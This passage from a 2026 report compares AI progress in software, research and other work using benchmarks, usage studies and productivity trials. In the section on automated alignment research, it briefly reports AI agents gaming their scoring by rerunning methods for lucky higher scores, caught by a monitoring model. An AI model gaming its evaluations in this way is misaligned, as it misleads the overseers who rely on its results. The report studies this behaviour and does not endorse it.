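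GDPval's tasks also come with the necessary files and a full description of what the client wants. The test therefore leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants, which can take up much of a working week. For example, it includes writing a nurse's care plan without the conversation with the patient that comes before it.

By contrast, AI systems failed almost all of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, including product designs, animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The projects had taken freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus,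 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

Long projects are hard in any field, so part of this low score comes from length. METR's software tests allow a rough estimate of this effect. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did on average in those tests, a model with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would complete about 20% of software tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. GPT-5 completed the freelance projects at less than a tenth of that rate. The comparison is loose, because many projects were longer than the median and a client's approval is a stricter standard than an automated test. Still, it suggests that AI in late 2025 was much worse at this mix of visual and technical work than at software tasks of similar length.

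These scores are from models released in 2025, so they show the gap at that time, not the current one. Both tests cover much more than software, and their scores probably differ more because of the kind of work than because of the occupation. GDPval tasks are shorter, and many end in a document or spreadsheet, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or a set of drawings that must match.

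Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six more recent models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities. The test covered only one small employer with high standards, and it didn't compare that employer's work with software development.

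### Tidy tests and untidy work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make AI look much better at real work than it is, because researchers need to score them mechanically and so favour tasks with a clear right answer. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

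Part of that difference could come from the extrapolation. Naam's figures are predictions of a model's score on METR's tasks, based on a general index of AI capabilities, and METR doesn't trust its older tasks for measuring the best models. But the choice of curve is unlikely to explain a 33-fold difference, because in METR's analysis reasonable alternatives raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would widen the gap.

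METR largely accepts the point about tidy tasks. It describes its own as "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. In follow-up research, agents' performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automated scoring. For example, a program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that a colleague would refuse to add it to the company's code.

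METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, some meant to test the judgement that research requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on the new tasks than on coding. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness isn't fixed.

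Tidy tests could distort the apparent order in which occupations are being automated if they overstate AI's ability more in software than in other fields. If they make AI's software horizon look 30 times too long but its computer-use horizon about right, software's lead of 40 to 100 times would shrink to between 1.3 and 3.3 times. If they exaggerate both horizons equally, the lead stays the same. OSWorld also uses short, automatically scored tasks, so its scores probably overstate AI's ability too. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in every field, but doesn't know how large the gap is or whether it is growing.

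Data from inside AI companies shows that AI is less capable in software than tests with neatly defined tasks imply. It cannot show whether AI is better at software than at other work, because the work at those companies is largely software and research. To show that AI is no better at software than at other work, someone would need similar data from an accounting firm or an insurance office, with staff recording which of their real assignments AI completed.

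### Why software might be ahead

There are four common explanations for software's lead, and they make different predictions about when other work will catch up.

One reason AI has improved faster at software than at other work is that computers can check the results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A coding task can come with tests that run in seconds, so a company can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy.

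AI's strong results in maths contests fit this explanation, because maths has fewer jobs and a smaller market than software but its answers are just as easy to check. If ease of checking is the main cause, then AI should catch up fairly soon at reconciling accounts and finding errors in invoices, while public relations and management should stay behind. Better ways of scoring work without clear right answers, such as having one AI model grade another, would narrow the gap.

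Automatic checking is probably not enough by itself. OSWorld scores its tasks automatically, and AI was still far behind on them in 2025. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems, also has clear scores, but Epoch AI found no similar speed-up there. Epoch AI suggests this is because models work on WeirdML without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. It also says it could have missed a speed-up, because the data from before reasoning models covers only about a year.

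Another explanation is the supply of training data. Programmers have published a great deal of code, often with a record of every change and the reason for it. Few people have published similar records of office tasks such as filling in insurance forms. Davidson expected AI research to be automated early partly for this reason, and it could explain why computer use started so far behind. If this explanation is right, other work should catch up when employers start recording how their staff do it, and fields that already have such records should move first.

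Self-driving shows that plentiful data does not guarantee fast progress. Tesla has collected vast amounts of driving footage from its customers' cars, yet its self-driving system improved far more slowly than AI did in software. Driving is very different from desk work, however, since a single mistake can kill someone and the car has to react within a fraction of a second.

Barriers to use are a third explanation, although they explain how much people use AI better than how it performs on tests. A programmer can usually install a coding agent and undo its mistakes, but a hospital has to protect patients' records, and a court may require a qualified person to sign a document. If such barriers are the main reason people use AI more for software, AI should already do well on tests of clerical and professional work that employers have not yet handed over. GDPval's results point in that direction,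 and so does the large gap between how exposed clerical jobs are to AI and how few clerks use it. Other occupations could then catch up without new advances in AI, but only as fast as laws, contracts and office systems change.

The barriers may also indirectly affect AI's ability. Where people can use AI freely, AI companies earn money from it and see where it fails, which helps them improve the next model. Software could therefore keep its lead for some time even if it was originally no easier to automate than other work.

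Finally, AI developers may have worked harder on software. They employ many programmers, they sell coding tools, and they want AI to help with their own research. Epoch AI notes that companies have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. If this explanation is right, AI should improve quickly in other fields once developers turn to them. The rise in OSWorld scores from 47% to 75% within about three months looks like an example, since OpenAI had made computer use a selling point of the newer model.

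Comparing AI's progress in bookkeeping and public relations could help to tell these explanations apart. A computer can check whether accounts balance, but most companies keep their accounts private. Huge numbers of press releases are public, but nobody can automatically check whether one is good. If checking matters most, AI should get good at bookkeeping first. If public data matters most, it should get good at public relations first. If developers' priorities matter most, it should first get good at whichever field has more paying customers.

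On the evidence so far, AI's lead in software seems better explained by how easily the work can be checked and by AI developers' priorities than by the amount of training data alone. Results from maths contests, computer use and GDPval suggest that AI can progress quickly outside software when the tasks are clear and developers are trying to improve at them. AI's ability to do routine desk work is therefore unlikely to stay far behind its ability to do software work for many years. These results are weaker evidence about work where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, because developers have less to train on and researchers have fewer ways to measure progress.

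## Research work: which parts AI does

Research includes choosing a question, designing studies, gathering data, running experiments, analysing the results and judging the answer. Researchers can check a program that cleans a dataset in seconds, but they may need a decade to learn whether a question was worth asking. AI has got much further with some parts of research than with others, so an impressive result in one part is weak evidence about research as a whole.

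### What scientists use AI for

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions on consumer accounts in August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 took place in chat or Cowork and 78,135 in Claude Code. Park (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a detailed summary in Korean. One classifier picked out the sessions that involved scientific research, and another matched each session to a task in SciNet, a database that describes research much as O*NET describes jobs. SciNet also includes estimates of how much time researchers spend on its 7,262 tasks. The table shows four of the study's eight task groups. The time shares exclude teaching, peer review and other non-research work.

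| Part of research | Share of research time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists often use Claude for analysis and writing, but use it relatively little for the work they consider most important. In a survey, 528 scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results and data gathering second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences, where data often comes from a laboratory or clinic, so statisticians might have ranked data gathering lower.

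Anthropic suggests several reasons for the gap. Gathering data often involves physical work. Some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas or doubt that AI has good ones, and others may discuss ideas in a session that the classifier labels as analysis. The gap also depends on the product. On Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, 8% of sessions were about ideas, slightly more than the share of research time spent on them.

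The main finding in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) is that AI use follows what AI is good at more closely than what scientists value. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's ratings of AI ability made up about twice as large a share of chat and Cowork use as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code use. AI was hardly used for tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

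These comparisons depend heavily on language models, which generated SciNet, the ability ratings and the session labels. In a test on 5,000 invented transcripts, the classifier labeled the field correctly 83% of the time and the task 69% of the time. Errors of this size matter less for broad groups such as data analysis, but a wrong time estimate could make a whole group look overused or underused.

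In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists who were exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or criticise it. AI therefore has some influence on which questions scientists consider, though people still seem to make most of the choices.

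Chatbot records also leave out the specialised AI models that predict protein structures or the weather. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that they used such models about as much as coding assistants. These models generate data, make predictions and classify samples, so AI may contribute more to data gathering than the 11.5% in the table suggests.

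AI use varies as much between fields as between tasks. Computer science has 4.3% of the world's researchers but 32.7% of the research sessions on Claude Code. Park notes that the classifier assigned fields by research topic, so a biologist's programming did not count as computer science. AI and machine learning, a subfield of computer science, has 1.2% of researchers and 15.2% of Claude Code research sessions, almost 13 times its share of researchers. Chemistry and medicine have a smaller share of sessions than of researchers.

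Many researchers had not yet handed analysis over to agents in early 2026, even in fields that rely on data. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents that write and run the analysis themselves.

### Designing and running AI experiments

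AI's ability to do AI research is unusually easy to test because the experiments mostly run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results, on problems chosen for them. It used eight open-ended tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. The model decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code and reports what happened. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

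Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best expert. At that rate, if the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would need about 17. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. The efficiency estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 is probably better than these experts at this part of research, but the advantage could be small.

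The rate of improvement is less clear because it depends on the measure. The best models have improved much faster since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, with a doubling time of about three months instead of 14. Their doubling time when measured by final score has stayed at 14.6 months. Both trends can be real if scores rise quickly early in a run and then level off. A model that finishes slightly above an expert may have passed the expert's score much earlier, saving a lot of computing. The faster trend therefore matters most to a company that is short of computing power.

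In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents more of the research process. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the other agents. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before each run.

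For all ten problems, the agents found methods that also worked on a test they had never seen. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method worked almost as well as training on correct answers.

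Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers closed 20% on average. These results are less impressive than they first look. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

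Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed help choosing an approach. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents mostly built on published work. When the task was to reduce flattery, 98% of their methods used a version of one existing technique.

The agents depended entirely on people to decide what counted as success. People chose the ten problems, picked the tests and set a check to make sure the training did not damage the models' other abilities. All ten winning methods passed this check even though they made the models somewhat worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which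 did nothing to improve the method.

### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers make many important decisions before there is anything to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

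Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they had talked through their differences and felt strongly confident, and to 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The test therefore consists of unusually clear cases, and experts would do worse on the closer decisions that research managers often face.

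The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so progress in other areas had apparently not carried over to this one.

Models may be failing because they give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this. A proposal can answer its question directly and still be a bad use of six months. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. If too much weight on directness is the main problem, better instructions or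 training could fix it fairly quickly.

### Why TasteVal and TASTE can both be right

TasteVal and TASTE both test what researchers call taste, but different parts of it. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and the model gets the result of each experiment before it chooses the next. A bad guess uses some computing, and the score shows that it was bad. In TASTE, the model has to compare two projects that nobody has carried out. It gets no feedback, and often no quick experiment could show which project is better.

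Another difference is that TasteVal scores what the experiments achieved, while TASTE scores agreement with experts' opinions. If the experts were wrong about a proposal, a model that judged it correctly would lose a point. TASTE is therefore good evidence that models do not share experts' judgment, but weaker evidence that following the models would lead to worse research. Testing that would require carrying out both projects in many of the pairs and comparing the results.

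A model that is worse than an expert at choosing research projects can partly make up for it by running experiments more efficiently. Suppose an expert picks the better of two projects 77% of the time and a model does so 60% of the time, but the expert needs 2.3 times as much computing to carry one out. The model could then run both projects with about 87% of the computing the expert needs for one, and keep the better result. Chen and colleagues' agents worked in much the same way, trying about 150 methods on each problem.

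This only works if the results show which project was better. Much AI safety research concerns systems that do not exist yet, or asks whether a model is hiding something, and wrong answers to such questions can look convincing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating this research could lead people to believe a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Producing more results does not help much when the hard part is judging them.

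### Proofs, calculations and scientific programs

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a result is correct, so an AI system can propose thousands of candidate solutions and keep the few that work. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that this approach has improved bounds (limits on an unknown quantity) for problems that had been open for decades.

*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) cites a September report in *Quanta Magazine* that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. AI can now do what used to be the hardest part of some mathematical research. But people chose these problems, and mathematicians already knew the answers would matter, so the results are much weaker evidence that AI can decide which new problem is worth working on for a whole career.

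Theoretical physics has a similar division. Von Hippel, a former physicist, describes a hard calculation he set as a public challenge to AI companies. People knew how to do it in principle, but it seemed to need too much computation. He chose it over a problem that needed a new idea, because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude solved the calculation about a month after he set the challenge.

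In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026), a physics professor, let Claude look for problems that suited it. He built a set of tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but not very interesting until he brought in experts from each field to steer the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. Claude could produce plenty of possible questions, but people had to pick out the ones that mattered. This is one scientist's experience, but it fits the results of TASTE.

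Scientific programming lies between these cases. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reports that agents had up to 12 hours to improve working programs, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 tasks. AI did much worse on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 complete workflows that scientists drew from their own research. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 5, completed 30%. Some of the difference is due to Opus 5 being an older model, but the tasks also differ. An agent that starts with a working program can measure whether each change helps, while a full workflow gives it many more chances to make undetected mistakes.

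### Research that waits for physical experiments

The need for laboratory experiments slows research even when AI has good ideas. In biomedical research, unlike in mathematics, each test is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question, according to Zitnik. Several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed, but Zitnik notes that examples of AI revising its hypotheses in response to experiments are still mostly anecdotal.

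As a hypothetical example, a computer that takes one second per check can go through 1,000 candidates in 17 minutes, while a laboratory that tests ten at a time and takes a week per batch needs almost two years. If AI makes it ten times easier to think of candidates, a mathematician using the computer gets more answers, but the laboratory mainly ends up with more candidates waiting to be tested.

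Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions, though they estimate that AI saves them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up quantitative, computer-based work and moves the bottleneck to physical experiments and validation. The survey relies on self-reports, and heavy AI users may have been more willing to answer.

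Choosing experiments well matters more in a laboratory because trying everything is too expensive. A poor choice wastes a few hours of computing in TasteVal, but can waste years and put patients at risk in a clinical study. AI's weakness at judging research may therefore hold back medicine more than mathematics. *The Scientist* interviewed three researchers who had tried Claude Science and planned to keep using it, but wanted it to be more critical of data. One of them, Lecoq, could get it to weigh the quality of papers to some extent, but thought that AI could not yet evaluate evidence as skeptically as scientists do.

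Robots and better simulations could reduce the time spent on experiments. A specialised model that predicts a protein's structure can replace some experiments, and an automated laboratory can run tests overnight. Researchers still have to wait for cells to grow or for patients to recover.

### Several places in the ordering

Different parts of research fall at different points in the order of automation. AI is at least as capable at proofs and well-defined calculations as it is at software. Its ability at AI experiments with a fixed goal is level with software or close behind, since Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. Laboratory work is much closer to other physical jobs in the order. Choosing questions comes later than analysis, but its place relative to other occupations is unclear because nobody has run a test like TASTE on the decisions of managers, editors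 or investors.

The tasks AI does worst can limit how much it speeds up research. Data gathering takes 28.6% of research time in SciNet's estimates. If AI did everything else instantly but could not speed up data gathering, researchers would finish projects at most 3.5 times as fast. The true limit varies by field, since a statistician may be able to download data while a chemist has to produce it in a laboratory.

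Anthropic's study includes an economic model of these differences. In the model, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities, and rises 15- or 16-fold if AI automates every non-physical step. The gains are much smaller in biology and chemistry because those fields involve more physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The researchers present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions. Automating every non-physical step would also include choosing the research questions, the step where evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

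Researchers' jobs could also change more slowly than research does. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, peer review and other work outside research. On that estimate, data analysis is about a tenth of the job. AI could take over all data analysis and still leave a university researcher with most of a week's work, while a programmer who handed over all coding might have much less left to do.

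The parts of research that AI does well make up a larger share of AI research than of any other field. AI research needs no cells or patients, and its experiments often produce a score within hours. It is still physically limited by the chips that companies have to buy and power. A model that gets the same result from less than half the computing eases that limit directly, whereas faster data analysis does little for a biologist who is waiting for a cell culture. This supports Davidson's expectation that AI research would be automated early, at least for experiments whose goal people have already chosen.

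## Experiments on how much time AI saves

Randomised trials can measure how much sooner workers finish a job with AI, which can't be learned from records of what people ask AI to do or tests of what it can do. These trials randomly assign which workers get AI or which tasks allow it. If a trial is large enough, the two groups are alike except for AI, so a clear difference in their work is probably due to AI. Comparing workers who chose to use AI with those who didn't is less reliable, because the people who take up AI first may already be more productive.

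### METR's 2025 trial

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly jobs of an hour or two, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

The developers had expected AI to save about 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved about 20%. This later estimate was wrong by almost 40 percentage points. Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, including the survey figure of 2.2% of all work hours, could be wrong in the same way.

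METR measured the 19% slowdown with models that are now nearly two years old and people who knew their own code extremely well. It is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects programmers, and METR's later data suggest a speedup.

### The follow-up, and developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved any time.

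METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

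If developers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, the result can change a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 26% of the time. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

Agents also made it harder to record how long tasks took. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the developer counts the waiting time towards the agent's task, much of the saving goes unrecorded. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

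*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of these missing savings in the data METR did collect. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. An estimate that deliberately favored such tasks and developers was about 20%. That estimate is a useful guide only if the missing tasks resemble the ones developers submitted, and a task that shrinks from 20 hours to two is far outside that range.

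METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. As AI improves and saves more time, more people will refuse to work without it for a study, which will make trials of this kind less reliable.

### Newer experiments with agents

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes the largest recent trial of coding agents. Economists recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Six months later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

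Social science papers often take longer than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. The 14% could also understate the agent's effect on people who use it, because the trial compared people with and without free access. Only 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The gap was nine percentage points for data cleaning and 11 for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions.

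Anthropic's data also show why randomisation matters. Researchers who had adopted coding agents by choice produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader gave their work higher marks. The agents may have caused some of that difference, but giving researchers access at random produced no extra papers in six months, so much of it may be because the researchers who chose to adopt agents already differed from those who didn't.

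A much smaller industry study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), found that AI agents were of little benefit to developers writing software that controls robots. It compared their work with and without agents on two days. Only one task, which involved highly repetitive code, went as well or better with an agent on both days. The researchers had expected a larger benefit because of their earlier tests in a tidier setting. They think inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality had narrowed by the second day.

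AI may also have drawbacks that appear only after a task is finished. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when people used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A developer who finishes sooner but understands the code less well may later lose some of the time saved to debugging.

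### Company trials of coding assistants

Before agents, the main coding assistant was GitHub Copilot, which at first only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with Copilot took 56% less time to write a small web server. Cui and colleagues later tested Copilot in the everyday work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that developers with access completed 26% more tasks and that less experienced developers gained the most.

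The effect also varied by employer. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites results in which Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review) by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by 8% to 9% at Accenture.

Developers using Copilot took 56% less time in the short experiment, which is equivalent to completing about 126% more tasks per hour. In the companies, they completed 26% more tasks in the same hours, which is equivalent to spending about 21% less time on each. Measured by tasks per hour, Copilot's effect was almost five times as large in the short experiment as in the companies. Building the web server was a self-contained job with clear instructions, whereas company developers also have to understand old code and agree on changes with colleagues.

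### Customer support, writing, consulting and office work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. They compared workers who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it, which provides weaker evidence than a fully randomised trial. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices.

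Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and graders rated their work higher, with weaker writers gaining the most.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Both kinds of task were ordinary consulting work, so the average effect of AI across the occupation would depend heavily on how often each kind comes up.

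Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave some office workers an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. They report that the assistant saved individual workers meaningful amounts of time, especially on email, but that there was little sign of change in how much work they did or what kind. Workers may have spent the saved time on things the study did not measure, or had a less hurried day.

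### Whether software gains more

| Work | Design | AI and date | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, one set task | Randomised | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 56% less time |
| Programming at three companies | Randomised, 4,867 developers | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks, or 21% less time each |
| Open-source programming | Randomised by task, 16 developers | Chatbots and early agents, early 2025 | 19% more time |
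| Open-source programming, follow-up | Randomised by task, 57 developers | Newer agents, from August 2025 | 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, both uncertain |
| Customer support | Gradual introduction, about 5,000 workers | Assistant based on GPT-3, 2020–21 | 14–15% more output, or 12–13% less time per case |
| Professional writing | Randomised, 453 people | ChatGPT, 2023 | 40% less time, better quality |
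| Consulting | Randomised, 758 people | GPT-4, 2023 | About 25% faster on suitable tasks, more errors on another |
| Office work | Randomised | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Less time on email, little change in tasks |
| Social science | Randomised, 400 people with access plus a control group | Claude Code, 2026 | 14% more projects, no more papers |

In the closest comparisons, AI saved a somewhat larger share of time in software than in other work. On short assigned tasks, it saved 56% of the time in programming and 40% in writing. In ordinary jobs, it saved about 21% per task at the three software employers and 12% to 13% in customer support. But the results varied much more within software, from 56% less time to 19% more, than between software and other work.

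The dates alone could explain the differences between occupations. The support workers used a model from before ChatGPT, and the writing and consulting trials used models from 2023. The table doesn't show how much time current agents save support workers or consultants, so we can't tell from it whether AI has come to save more time in software than in those jobs since coding agents arrived.

The measured gains also depend on how experienced the workers are. In customer support, novices gained 34%, more than the 26% average for programmers in the company trials. A support centre staffed by novices would therefore have appeared to gain more than software, even with the same AI and the same work. METR chose very experienced people, who may have had the least to gain from early AI.

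The trials also measure different outcomes, from hours on a task to projects started. Even within software, Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses only five. A review cited in *Queue & AI* (2026) puts typical gains higher in randomised trials (20% to 60%) than in field experiments (15% to 30%). Comparing a trial of a set task in one occupation with a field experiment on real work in another could therefore make the first occupation wrongly appear ahead.

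### A trial that would compare occupations

A fair comparison would test several occupations over the same months, with the same AI model and equally good tools for each. A coding agent that can open every file would have an advantage over a chatbot that can't open the billing system. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams to work with or without AI for several months, to give people time to learn to use it and reorganise their work.

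They would also draw the tasks at random from each team's normal workload, so that workers could not withhold the ones AI helps with most. The main result would be human hours per piece of work that a customer or manager accepts, including time spent checking AI's output and fixing mistakes. Because the tasks would represent the whole working week, the share of hours saved would apply to the occupation's work as a whole.

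A trial comparing how much time AI saves in two occupations would have to be large. METR's result for 47 new developers was uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. If the result for another occupation were equally uncertain, the difference between the two would be uncertain by about 17 points, too much to distinguish a saving of 20% from one of 30%. Reducing that uncertainty to five points would take about 540 workers in each occupation, if the results varied as much as METR's.

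METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments to get more people to comply. It is also considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop people from choosing what to submit but would make the work less like their real jobs. Assigning each person to work always with or always without AI would solve the same problem, but many workers would have to give up AI for months, which could put off even more of the people who depend on it most.

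### From more code to finished software

Large savings on a task can shrink before they reach the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when hidden AI use was less common. It was not a randomised trial. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

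| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not measured |

Adding up the effects of the three kinds of tool gives about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The gap between the two is slightly exaggerated, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits still rise by 145%.

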